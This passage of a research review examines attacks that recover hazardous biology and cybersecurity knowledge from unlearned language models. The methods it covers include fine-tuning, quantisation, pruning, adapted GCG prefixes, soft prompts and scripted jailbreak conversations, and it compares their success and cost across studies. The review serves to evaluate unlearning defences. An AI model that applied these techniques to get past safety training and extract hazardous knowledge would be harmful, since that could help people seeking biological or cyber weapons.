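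Across the methods that tried to protect other abilities, unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. The 83% figure appears to use the quantised original model as its baseline. For gradient ascent with the penalty, Zhang and colleagues report 89%, which matches the unlearned model's 4-bit score of 75.6 divided by the quantised original's 85.3. Measured against the full-precision original, the figure would be 76%, still a very large recovery.

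Larger weight changes should survive rounding, so Zhang and colleagues tried to produce them by raising the learning rate and updating only the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. This lowered the 4-bit score from 75.6 to 16.4 for gradient ascent with the penalty. But with gradient difference, it reduced the model's score on a test of factual questions from 6.7 to zero even before quantisation. The method was also very sensitive to its settings.

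### Distance from the original weights

The rounding result suggests that unlearned knowledge returns quickly because unlearning changes the weights only slightly. Developers keep the changes small to protect the model's other abilities, which leaves an attacker little to reverse. If so, moving the weights further should make unlearning more robust, and some researchers have used the distance between the original and unlearned weights to predict how well a model resists recovery.

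Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) show in *Distance Is Not Enough* that a tester who judges robustness by how far a model's weights have moved can rate a model as robust when it has forgotten almost nothing. They added random noise to Qwen2.5-14B, which moved its weights almost as far as their own unlearning method had. The model's cybersecurity score fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, and fine-tuning then recovered nothing because so little knowledge had been lost.

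Chen and colleagues propose looking at which weights moved. They call a weight forget-critical if it is large and receives stronger activations on forget-set text than on retain-set text, and retain-critical in the opposite case. Their score, the Forget–Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), is

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

where F and R list how forget-critical and retain-critical each weight is, D lists the squared changes made by unlearning, and cos is the cosine similarity. A high score means that unlearning concentrated on forget-critical weights.

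During fine-tuning, the gradient for a weight is proportional to the activation that the weight receives. If retain-set text produces almost no activation at a weight, fine-tuning on that text can hardly move it, so the change that unlearning made will stay. This protection weakens once the attacker has some of the forget set, which activates those weights again.

Across 30 working models, the amount of knowledge recovered under an attack that used both forget and retain data had a rank correlation of −0.78 with FRAG and −0.36 with distance. Without the models made by Chen and colleagues' own method, the correlations were −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance. FRAG mainly separates methods that alter selected weights from those that alter nearly all of them, and is less useful for ranking methods of the second type.

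### Shared gradients and dominant components

FRAG compares weight changes with activations, but a related explanation compares gradients directly. Let g_f be the gradient of the ordinary training loss on the forget set and g_d the gradient on some other data. *Confess What You Know* (2026) uses a first-order approximation for one step of gradient ascent with learning rate η:

change in loss on the other data ≈ η · (g_f · g_d)

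By the same approximation, one step of ordinary fine-tuning on the other data changes the forget-set loss by about −η · (g_f · g_d). If the two gradients point in similar directions, unlearning damages the model's performance on the other data, and fine-tuning on that data brings the forgotten text back. If they are perpendicular, neither happens, at least for small steps.

Forget and retain gradients can be very similar. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) measured cosine similarities of 0.990 and 0.999 between them in two networks of types mainly used for images. These figures may not hold for language models, but the explanation fits several of the recovery results. In Chen and colleagues' tests, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 44.6% to 27.0%, and fine-tuning on the retain set alone raised it to 42.4%. In the other experiments, fine-tuning on gibberish or general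 Wikipedia text, which probably share less of their gradient with the forget set, recovered little.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked at activations instead. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few dominant directions account for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along these directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. For a direction with variance σ², their simplified theory predicts

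share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−k · σ² · T)

where T is the number of relearning steps and k is a constant. If k · σ² · T is 3 for a dominant direction, relearning reverses 95% of the change. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3% in the same time.

Their remedy is to ignore the dominant directions when calculating the unlearning loss, so that training has to use the minor ones. They tested it by fine-tuning on 80% of the forget questions and measuring accuracy on the remaining 20%. On WMDP cybersecurity questions, where the original model scored 57.6%, the results were:

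| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After relearning | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% |
| RMU, minor directions only | 28.8% | 53.9% | 87% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 94% |
| MLP Breaking, with gradient filtering | 20.2% | 37.2% | 45% |
| MLP Breaking, with gradient filtering and minor directions only | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% |

MLP Breaking trains some of the model's internal outputs to become perpendicular to their original values. Gradient filtering, an earlier technique, removes dominant components from each weight update. Most of the improvement came from gradient filtering, while using minor directions made little difference on its own. With the combination, an unlearned model resisted this attack much better than one trained with ordinary RMU, and its MMLU score was almost unchanged, at 64.7% compared with 65.1%.

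### Training for a flat minimum

Another explanation is that unlearning can end in a sharp minimum of the forget loss, which is low when the model appears to have forgotten. A small change to the weights then raises the loss sharply and easily undoes the unlearning. For example, if relearning moves a single weight by 0.1 from the value that unlearning found, the loss increases by 1 in a sharp minimum where it rises as 100 times the square of the distance, but by only 0.01 where it rises as the square alone.

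Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, give an example of how little training an attacker may need. One pass over 20, 40 or 60 forget samples was enough to revert a Zephyr-7B model that NPO had unlearned. Their response was sharpness-aware minimisation, a technique that developers already used to help models generalise. It trains against the worst small change δ to the weights θ:

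minimise over θ: [maximum of ℓ_f(θ + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ] + λ · ℓ_r(θ)

where ℓ_f and ℓ_r are the forget and retain losses, ρ limits the size of the change, and λ sets the balance. In practice, each training step estimates the worst δ by moving a distance ρ in the direction where ℓ_f rises fastest. The forget term is then approximately

ℓ_f(θ) + ρ · ‖gradient of ℓ_f at θ‖

so training penalises steep slopes as well as a high loss. This resembles adversarial training, but the imagined attacker changes the weights instead of the prompt.

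Fan and colleagues report that sharpness-aware unlearning consistently improved resistance to relearning on WMDP and MUSE, and also helped against input-level attacks. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) has since extended the idea to models that process images, to remove hallucinations. However, the protection is local because training considers only weight changes up to size ρ, and an attacker who fine-tunes for longer can move the weights further. Xiao, Xu and colleagues also found that sharpness-aware unlearning still acts mainly on the dominant directions, which relearning reverses easily.

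### How long unlearning lasts

Chen and colleagues measured how recovery progresses with repeated passes over the combined forget and retain sets. They used facts about TOFU's invented authors and Llama-3.2-1B. Their measure, extraction strength, is higher when the model needs less of the answer as a prompt before it can complete the rest, and its maximum is 1. FRP (Forget–Retain Pruning) is their own unlearning method, which deletes forget-critical weights:

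| Passes over the data | Never trained on the forget set | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

They conclude that the knowledge eventually returns with every unlearning method, and that the methods differ in how quickly this happens. RMU looked the most thorough before the attack but failed the fastest. However, the attack data included the forgotten answers, so the control model, which had never seen them before, also improved, to 0.365. Part of the other models' later improvement must therefore be new learning. The early figures are more informative, because after one pass the control had hardly changed while RMU had regained a great deal.

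FRP slows recovery but also damages the model's general ability. On Qwen2.5-14B, it lowered the MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%, while RMU lowered it only to 78.2%. When Chen and colleagues compared versions with similar general ability, the FRP versions still recovered less than the RMU versions, so the damage alone does not explain FRP's advantage.

### Tests of tamper resistance in 2026

A model can seem to resist tampering because unlearning has ruined its general abilities. When Chen and colleagues used gradient ascent on Zephyr-7B, its cybersecurity score fell to 24.3% and was still only 25.4% after fine-tuning, but its MMLU score had also fallen to 24.7%, about chance level. To account for this, *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) measures internal changes on the forgotten subject and on general text separately, then tries a modest relearning attack on 11 unlearned versions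 of Llama-3.1-8B.

The model unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points, averaged over biology and cybersecurity, and the one unlearned with an adaptive version of RMU regained 30. Some other models regained very little because their general behaviour had already collapsed, and others because unlearning had barely changed them. Models with larger internal changes on the forgotten subject tended to recover more, with a rank correlation of 0.65.

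*Representational Inertia* (2026) inserts activations from the original model into the unlearned one and recovers the removed knowledge, but it acknowledges that the original model may be supplying the answers. Anyone able to run this attack already has the original model, so it is useful for studying unlearning but hardly a practical threat. *RepSelect* (2026) uses different questions for relearning and scoring, as Xiao, Xu and colleagues do.

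*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that knowledge removed by its own method does not return after further training on the retain set, even when the method removes four topics in turn. Chen and colleagues' results show why a test with retain data alone is too weak to settle whether the knowledge can be recovered. On Llama-3.2-3B, an RMU model that had unlearned a tenth of TOFU's authors had an extraction strength of 0.034. One pass over the retain set raised it to 0.058, one pass over the forget set to 0.075, and one pass over both together to 0.810.

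## Experiments that attack unlearned models through inputs and through weights

Fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation can recover much of what unlearning suppressed, but someone who can only send messages to a model cannot use these methods. Several groups have therefore attacked the same unlearned models through both text and weights. If the attacks on weights recovered much more than the attacks through text, that would mean either that fine-tuning had rebuilt part of the knowledge or that the search for effective text was too weak.

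### Unlearning and refusal training on the same model

Łucki and colleagues compared three versions of Zephyr-7B. The first was the public RMU model. They fine-tuned the other two on multiple-choice questions that a GPT-4 model had written from the papers in the forget and retain sets. The second used NPO with an added retain loss, and the third used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. For each hazardous question, the better answer was one of 80 refusals and the worse answer was the correct option.

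DPO only teaches the model to refuse, so it serves as a baseline. An unlearning method that is no harder to undo than DPO has little advantage over refusal training.

Unlearning failed the test if any method recovered substantial accuracy, either without changing the weights or by fine-tuning on data that reveals almost nothing about the removed knowledge.

### Adapting GCG to unlearning

Li and colleagues reported that GCG did not work against RMU, which disrupts activations instead of teaching refusal. A suffix comes after the question, when the disruption has already begun.

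Łucki and colleagues therefore put the adversarial string in front of the question, to stop the model from recognising the topic. Their target was the text that the original Zephyr-7B wrote in reply, and they added a second term to the loss. In outline, it is

L(p) = token-forcing loss + λ · average of ‖h_unlearned(p, x) − h_original(p, x)‖²

where p is the prefix, x is the question and the reply, h is a token's activation at a chosen layer, and λ sets the balance. The second term reaches zero when the prefix makes the unlearned model process the text exactly as the original would. For RMU, differences at early tokens count for more, since any disruption there spreads to the rest.

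They optimised the prefixes on six questions that the original model had answered correctly and the unlearned model answered wrongly, then tested them on all 1,273 biology questions. The target text could contain answers to the six questions, but those questions account for less than half a percentage point of the final score.

The search for a prefix requires the weights of both the unlearned model and the original. An attacker who has the original does not need the prefix, but one who lacks it might be able to make a substitute by fine-tuning the unlearned model. The finished prefix is ordinary text that anyone could send. The method is awkward as a practical attack but useful for testing what the weights contain.

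### How much each attack recovered

The original model scored 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions. The table gives accuracy under each attack, with the recovered share in brackets:

| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Adversarial prefix | 53.9% (70%) | 46.0% (47%) | 49.0% (58%) |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set samples | 62.4% (94%) | 47.4% (51%) | 57.3% (81%) |
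| Removing a direction at each layer | 64.7% (101%) | 45.1% (45%) | 50.7% (62%) |
| Pruning | 54.0% (70%) | 40.4% (31%) | 50.4% (62%) |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8% (6%) | 38.6% (26%) | 48.2% (56%) |

For RMU, text alone recovered 70% of the lost score and fine-tuning recovered most of the rest. For NPO, the two attacks did about equally well. When Łucki and colleagues repeated the test with the chat template, the prefix did slightly better on NPO than fine-tuning (49.4% against 47.6%). So fine-tuning is not always much stronger than text, even when the same researchers run both attacks on the same model.

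Both attacks recovered more from the RMU model than from the DPO model. This result is the main support for the paper's conclusion that existing unlearning methods are not fundamentally different from safety training. NPO resisted the attacks better than DPO, which Łucki and colleagues interpret as a sign of deeper unlearning. NPO also lowered the MMLU score by six points, compared with one point for RMU.

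Fine-tuning also worked with data from outside the forget set. Ten samples from the retain set raised RMU to 61.6%, DPO to 57.0% and NPO to 52.7%, and 1,000 samples brought all three back to the original level. All these samples were multiple-choice questions, like the test, so part of the gain may come from the model relearning to answer questions in this format. This applies particularly to NPO and DPO, whose training had used the same format to teach them not to answer. The gain would still be recovery of suppressed knowledge, since practice with the format teaches no biology.

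The results for cybersecurity are similar. RMU had lowered the score from 42.6% to 27.7%. The prefix raised it to 35.3%, recovering 51% of the loss, and fine-tuning raised it to 41.7%, recovering 94%.

### A gate inside the RMU model

Łucki and colleagues ran the original and unlearned models on the same hazardous questions and took the difference between their average activations at each layer. They then removed the direction of this difference, much as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal. With RMU, this brought the score back to the original level. A version that used only the unlearned model, comparing its activations on hazardous and ordinary text, reached 54.6%.

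RMU therefore creates something like the gate from refusal training. The same intervention recovered less than half of what NPO had suppressed, so a single direction per layer describes NPO's effect less well than RMU's.

The logit lens reads answers from intermediate layers by converting their activations directly into scores for the letters A to D. It recovered over half of the lost score from the DPO model but almost none from the RMU model. A tester who relied on it would have judged RMU the most thorough of the three unlearning methods, although RMU was the easiest to undo by fine-tuning.

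RMU's effect also seems to depend on how a question is worded. Inserting stray characters at regular intervals made little difference to the score. But Łucki and colleagues also used the model's activations to find the words that triggered the disruption. When they broke up only those words, the RMU model scored within 2.2 points of the original model on the same altered questions. The altered questions also raised the accuracy of an RMU version of Mixtral-8x7B, a larger open model, by up to 29%. Breaking up a word adds no biological information to the question, so the knowledge most likely came from the model's weights.

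### Fluent answers and correct answers

An unattacked RMU model writes gibberish in reply to hazardous questions. Łucki and colleagues found it easy to produce a prefix that restored fluent, confident answers, but the answers were often wrong. Among the 24 prefixes they compared, those that gave the most fluent text varied widely in WMDP accuracy and did not necessarily include the most accurate ones.

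A grader that checks for coherent, compliant answers could count a prefix as a success even if it recovered hardly any knowledge. Conversely, a recovered WMDP score does not mean that an attacker has a usable assistant, because a model may give the correct letter the highest probability and still be unable to write a readable explanation.

Several prefixes also worked well either with the chat template or without it, but not both. In the most extreme case, accuracy was 51.4% with the template and 31.2% without it. A tester who tried that prefix only without the template would have concluded that it barely worked.

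### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues ran a much broader comparison on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used eight methods to remove biology knowledge, saved eight versions of the model during each training run, and added one public model, for a total of 65 models. They tried five input-level attacks and six kinds of tampering on each.

The input-level attacks were GCG, AutoPrompt, a search guided by token probabilities (BEAST), a search in which another language model writes the attack text (based on PAIR), and a handwritten prompt. The tampering attacks changed the embeddings, changed the activations at one layer, pruned the weights, or fine-tuned the model in one of three ways. All attacks except fine-tuning used 64 questions that Che and colleagues kept out of the test.

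For each method, the table shows the version with the best balance between unlearning and general ability. Recovered shares are again in brackets, measured against the original model's unattacked score:

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best input-level attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% (18%) | 57% (70%) |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% (5%) | 66% (91%) |
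| ELM | 24% | 38% (30%) | 71% (102%) |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% (4%) | 67% (93%) |
| TAR | 28% | 29% (2%) | 36% (19%) |

ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) trains the model to write about the subject as a novice would. TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) simulates a fine-tuning attacker during training. The other three methods had results similar to those of representation rerouting or RMU. Input-text attacks raised their scores by one to seven points, and tampering with the weights raised them to 64% or 65%.

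Input-level attacks also raised the original model's score by five points, although it had no suppressed knowledge to recover. The attacks may have made the model better at taking the test. Part of RMU's eight-point gain could have the same cause, so even a recovered share of 18% may be too high.

Only TAR resisted tampering, but it badly damaged the model. On a conversation test scored from 0 to 1, the TAR model got 0.12 and the original got 0.78. Every method that preserved general ability lost at least 30 percentage points of its unlearning to some form of tampering.

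### Fine-tuning as a warning about inputs

On 64 of the 65 models, the best fine-tuning attack recovered at least as much suppressed behaviour as the best input-level attack. Che and colleagues also tested this pattern with a UK AI Security Institute input-level attack that only some of the team knew about. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

They suggest that testers use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might elicit. If a few steps of fine-tuning recover little from a model that still works properly, a prompt probably won't recover much either. But high recovery from fine-tuning doesn't mean that a prompt would recover as much. For representation rerouting, fine-tuning gave a worst-case estimate of 66%, while no prompt in the experiment exceeded 28%. A developer who keeps the weights private might reasonably consider 66% far too pessimistic.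 Most of the 65 models are successive versions from eight training runs on one base model, so they provide much less independent evidence than 65 unrelated models would.

To look for patterns across the attacks, Che and colleagues tabulated the gain in WMDP score for each model under each attack. In a principal component analysis of this table, three components accounted for 89% of the variation, which suggests that many of the attacks exploit related weaknesses. The gains from different input-level attacks were closely correlated, with coefficients of 0.78 to 0.97, while the gains from fine-tuning on biology papers followed a different pattern.

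Fine-tuning was therefore a strong attack but not especially similar to text attacks. Changing the embeddings or activations, pruning, and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text better predicted the success of input-level attacks. Including tampering attacks improved prediction modestly. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual worst cases rose from 0.77 with input-level attacks alone to 0.83 with tampering attacks included.

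### What the attacks cost

Che and colleagues counted how many times each attack ran the model forwards, to get an output, and backwards, to get gradients:

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
| AutoPrompt | 2,560–12,800 | 10–50 |
| Text written by another model | 1,920 | 0 |
| BEAST | 630 | 0 |
| Changing embeddings or activations | 600 | 600 |
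| Pruning | 224 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 1–16 | 1–16 |

Passes in different rows represent different amounts of work, because the attacks process different amounts of text at a time. The range for fine-tuning also omits some runs, since the paper's list of settings includes several with 25 or 50 steps. Fine-tuning still took far less compute than GCG. A single fine-tuning step on 64 harmless biology samples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

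The amount of computation matters most to a tester who has the weights and wants to know quickly whether knowledge remains. For an attacker, access to the weights may matter more. Once someone has found a universal prefix, other people can use it without the weights and without repeating the search.

The table also shows a weakness in the comparison. The GCG searches ran for only 10 to 50 steps and tested at most a tenth as many candidates as GCG's original configuration. For the gradient-based attacks, Che and colleagues normally reported the average over several runs, not the best. They also did not use a version of GCG designed for unlearning. Their results show that fine-tuning outperforms a modest search over text, but a longer or better adapted search might narrow the gap.

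### WMDP++ and the cost to safe knowledge

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) applies the adapted GCG to a wider range of unlearning methods. Its benchmark, WMDP++, extends WMDP by reporting the highest score across three input-level attacks: the adapted GCG and two scripted conversations, DIA and Crescendo. For each subject, it also adds 100 safe questions that are close to the hazardous ones, to check whether unlearning has damaged legitimate knowledge.

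The results for biology on Llama-3-8B, in per cent, were:

| Method | No attack | Best attack | Recovered share | Safe neighbouring questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69.1 | – | – | 100 | 60.1 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 7 | 26 | 40.2 |
| ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 44 | 48 | 53.9 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 62 | 36 | 49.0 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 79 | 29 | 37.1 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 84 | 38 | 53.8 |

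SimNPO is a version of NPO that does not need a frozen copy of the original model. OrthoGrad removes from each unlearning step the part that overlaps with the gradients of the retain set. Both looked about as thorough as RMU before the attack but lost most of their effect under it.

Diamant and colleagues conclude that RMU's erasure is much more robust. However, the RMU model scored 26% on the safe questions, about chance, and lost a third of its MMLU score. Its resistance may therefore come partly from general damage. In cybersecurity, the RMU version of Llama scored 23% on MMLU, so it had lost nearly all measurable ability, and the attacks gained nothing.

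Damage cannot be the whole explanation, because SimNPO caused about as much. The SimNPO model scored 29% on the safe questions and even lower than the RMU model on MMLU, yet the adapted GCG recovered 79% of its lost biology score. Its poor performance on ordinary questions must also have been largely due to suppression.

The safe questions may not measure expert knowledge very well. GPT-5.2 wrote them, and a human expert checked only the cybersecurity set. The two original models scored 98% and 100% in biology, far above their scores on WMDP, so the questions may be easier than their advanced vocabulary suggests. If they are, a fall to 26% is more striking.

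### Examples and conversations

In the mixture picture, a prompt full of correctly answered questions should bring out any expert component that remains in an unlearned model. Diamant and colleagues found that this usually failed. Most of the models' scores fell to about 25%, even when the examples came from the hazardous test itself. Several models scored exactly 24.67% with different kinds of examples, as they would if they chose the same letter every time. Che and colleagues also tried prompts with many examples, but left them out of their results because these prompts consistently failed.

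The exception was the ELM version of Zephyr-7B. It scored 26.6% without examples, 39.7% with examples from the hazardous test, and 55.8% with ordinary school and college biology questions as examples. The harmless examples helped most, so the improvement probably did not come from information in the examples. Instead, the examples may have moved the model away from answering like a novice, as ELM had taught it to.

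The scripted conversations need no access to the weights. They generally recovered little, but they were the most effective attack on the ELM model, where Crescendo reached 54.1%, compared with 49.3% for the adapted GCG.

### Why RMU withstands some input-level attacks

Łucki and colleagues used the adapted GCG to raise the score of the RMU version of Zephyr-7B from 29.9% to 53.9%, but Diamant and colleagues raised it only from 31.7% to 36.4%. Both groups attacked the same public model, and Diamant and colleagues used the code that Łucki and colleagues had published, so neither the model's training nor the basic method can explain the difference.

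The more likely explanation is how each group tuned and ran the attack. Diamant and colleagues kept a penalty on unnatural text, which rules out strings that might otherwise work. Łucki and colleagues had dropped that penalty. They also produced at least 24 prefixes of widely varying quality for this model, and their headline figure comes from a successful one. The chat template may also have contributed. Neither paper separates these factors.

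The Llama-3 results come from different RMU models as well as different attacks. The model in WMDP++ had lost much of its general ability. The model that Che and colleagues trained had lost much less, scoring 59% on MMLU compared with 64% for the original, but it was attacked with a short, unadapted search. RMU therefore seems to have resisted text attacks for at least two reasons, damage to the first model and a weak attack on the second.

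Low recovery through text is not good evidence in either case that RMU erased the knowledge. Che and colleagues raised their RMU model to 57% by tampering. The public Zephyr-7B model looks fairly robust on WMDP++, at 36.4%, but it reached 62.4% after fine-tuning on five samples. WMDP++ includes no attack on the weights, so its ranking indicates only which methods resist a particular set of prompts.

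### Soft prompts

A soft prompt is a set of embeddings that an attacker optimises directly. Like a text attack, it does not change the model's weights, but nobody can type it into a chat window. By a bit count like Fort's, a single soft token in Llama-2-7B can hold about 65,000 bits at 16-bit precision, compared with 15 for an ordinary token.

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, updated the embeddings e in small steps:

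e ← e − α · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to e)

where α is the step size. Because embeddings vary continuously, the attack avoids GCG's shortlists and sampling, and it can change all the positions at once.

They tested it on a version of Llama-2-7B that its developers had trained to forget Harry Potter, using 55 questions with short answers. The targets were affirmative openings without the answers, so the search had no direct information about them. The results were:

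| Model and method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Original model, one attempt | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, one attempt | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, 100 random samples | 27.8% |
| Soft prompt, final layer only | 25.5% |
| Soft prompt, intermediate layers included | 30.9% |
| Soft prompt and random sampling together | 38.2% |

The 3.6% and 30.9% scores are not comparable, because the first two rows allow a single attempt per question, while the last four count a question as correct if any of many attempts contained the answer. Random sampling without a soft prompt did nearly as well. Much of what looks like an almost complete recovery may therefore come from the number of attempts, and the original model would probably have scored higher under the same rule.

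Two results suggest that the soft prompts were releasing knowledge. A soft prompt that Schwinn and colleagues optimised on a quarter of the questions reached 28.6% on the rest. Longer soft prompts also did worse, with 25.5% for 20 soft tokens compared with 30.9% for one. If the soft prompts had worked by storing answers, the longer ones should have done better.

Schwinn and colleagues also tried the attack on Llama-2 models that had learned and then unlearned facts about TOFU's fictional authors. They measured the word overlap between the model's best response and the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Soft prompts raised the overlap from 0.28 to between 0.49 and 0.53 in models unlearned with gradient ascent, and from 0.26 to between 0.51 and 0.54 in those unlearned with gradient difference. Some of this overlap could come from repeating the question in a full sentence, so the number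 of recovered facts can't be read directly from these scores.

Soft prompts can take very little compute and memory to train. In an attack on refusals rather than unlearning, a universal soft prompt reached an 88.8% success rate in 30 steps. Fine-tuning took 50 steps to reach the same rate and used four times as much memory. When a search for adversarial text fails against an unlearned model, soft prompts are a useful check on that result because they avoid the difficulty of searching over tokens.

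### Suffixes found on the original model

The adapted GCG needs both versions of a model, but some suffixes work on an unlearned model that the attacker has never seen. In *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced the Dynamic Unlearning Attack, which optimises a universal suffix to make the forgotten answers more likely. They used NPO to make ten versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each trained to forget a different target, such as a famous author. They then optimised the suffix on either the unlearned models or the original.

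Suffixes found on the original model worked almost as well as those found on the unlearned models, and in one setting they worked better. So if a company publishes a model's weights and later offers an unlearned version only through a chat service, an attacker could search for a suffix using the published weights and send it to the service.

Yuan, Jin and colleagues tuned suffixes on the test questions themselves, on other questions about the same target, or on questions about different targets. Success fell as the tuning questions moved further from the test questions, as one would expect if some of a suffix's effect were specific to the questions it was tuned on. The second and third settings are better evidence of recovery, because in the first the search directly raised the probability of the correct answers to the test questions.

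The paper reports that the attack recovered knowledge on 55.2% of questions without access to the unlearned model, but the largest gain over the same questions with no suffix was 15.25 points. If both figures use the same scale, the unlearned models revealed the knowledge on about 40% of questions without an attack. The main problem would then be incomplete unlearning, which the suffix made somewhat worse.

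### Results from 2026 on other facts

Peleg and colleagues attacked three open models that had unlearned Harry Potter, Star Wars or Shakespeare by one of five methods. GCG's results varied more between models than the earlier experiments would suggest. It had some success on Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B but recovered nothing from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whichever unlearning method they used. The adapted GCG recovered most of the lost biology score from several unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B, so this failure probably has more to do with the attack than with Llama-3's ability to forget.

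They also tried to predict recovery without running an attack. They compared the activations for a question about a known character with those for the same question with the name changed, and measured how consistently the difference pointed in one direction. Models with more scattered differences were harder to attack with examples in the prompt, with a rank correlation of −0.51. Related measures of scatter had the opposite relationship with two other attacks, with correlations of 0.45 for GCG and 0.48 for adding a vector to the activations. A single measurement of the model's internals may therefore not be enough to rank unlearning methods, because a change that blocks one attack could make another easier.

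Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, used readable prompts instead of optimised strings. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the fictional authors in TOFU, then made it unlearn two of them. Another language model wrote and revised prompts about the removed facts, using approaches such as role-play, appeals to authority and unfinished sentences. The average success rates were 72.8% for NPO, 74.7% for SimNPO, 75.3% for the related method AltPO, and 84.3% for RMU, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning.

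RMU was the least resistant method here but the most resistant in WMDP++. It had also done worst on the ordinary measure of forgetting, so this version may have unlearned less. A method's rank depends on the details of its training and the attacks used, so a label such as "RMU" is not enough to predict how a particular model will behave.

The success rates probably also overstate recovery. A judge model scored each response for leakage from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success. A person checked the judge's verdicts on ten responses and found seven correct. In two of the three errors, the judge had counted a plausible but incorrect answer as a leak. In the paper's main example, a model correctly says that an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. Gupta and colleagues present this as recovered knowledge, but a model with no training data about the author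 could have guessed the city from his name.

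## Experiments that separate recovered knowledge from supplied knowledge

Łucki and colleagues' adversarial prefix raised an unlearned model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 29.9% to 53.9%, and they attributed the gain to knowledge that unlearning had left in the weights. Feng and colleagues object that the prefix itself may have supplied some of the answers. To settle this, researchers need experiments in which they know beforehand what knowledge the model contains.

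### How much a prefix can hold

The prefix had up to 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so the number of bits it could carry was

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500

The answer to a question with four options takes two bits. The test has about 1,300 questions and the attacked model got roughly 55% of them right, so Feng and colleagues estimate the information in its correct answers as

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430

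The prefix therefore had room for all of them. The estimate, if anything, favours Łucki and colleagues, because a model can get a quarter of the answers right by guessing. A prefix that stored the answers to 40% of the questions and left the model to guess the rest would also produce a score of 55%, with only 1,040 bits. An ideal code that tolerated errors would need fewer than 400 bits.

But a prefix can only carry information that the search had access to. Łucki and colleagues optimised theirs on six questions, using three sources of information. The first was the target replies, which could reveal the answers to those six questions, or 12 bits. The second was the original model's activations on the same six questions. The original model could answer many of the other 1,267 questions, but the search never ran it on them, and it is hard to see how its activations on six questions could reveal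 the correct letters for the rest. The third was the unlearned model itself, and anything the prefix took from there was still in the weights after unlearning.

The model would also have to decode the prefix, and nobody had trained it to read a table of answers from a string of odd tokens. In Fort's experiments on a small model, an attacker had to control about 8.3 bits of input text to fix one bit of output. At that rate, 1,500 bits of prefix would fix about 180 bits of output, or 90 answers. Fixing those answers instead of guessing them would add about five percentage points to the score, but the prefix added 24. Fort's ratio is only a rough guide for other models and searches.

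Choosing a prefix by its test score can leak information about the test. Łucki and colleagues compared at least 24 prefixes. If they chose the best one this way, the choice carried up to log₂ 24, or 4.6, bits. If all 24 were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, with a standard error of 1.4 points, the best would look about three points better than it was, which is too little to explain the gain.

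### A prefix from a model that had memorised the test

To support their objection, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted, then used seven of the questions to optimise a prefix on that copy. Adding the prefix to the test questions raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%, or about 177 more correct answers. They conclude that an optimised prompt can inject knowledge.

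In this search, the other answers could have come from the copy, which had memorised them and whose gradients shaped the prefix. The experiment does not show that they did. Feng and colleagues do not report results for a prefix optimised on a copy that had never seen the test. Such a prefix might also help, since Che and colleagues' input-level attacks raised an ordinary model's score from 70% to 75% with nothing suppressed.

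WMDP also contains cues unrelated to biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They also showed three larger models the answer options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%.

Before it received the prefix, the ordinary Llama-3.2-1B therefore scored worse than a rule that always picks the longest answer. A prefix that made the model use cues such as answer length, or stopped it from favouring one answer letter, could have produced much of the gain without supplying any answers. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because a model with one billion weights may be unable to use all the cues that a model with 70 billion can.

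The experiment does show that a higher score under an optimised prefix is not enough to prove that unlearning hid something. Nobody had unlearned anything from the ordinary Llama, and it still gained 14 points. Two changes to the design would help to identify the cause:

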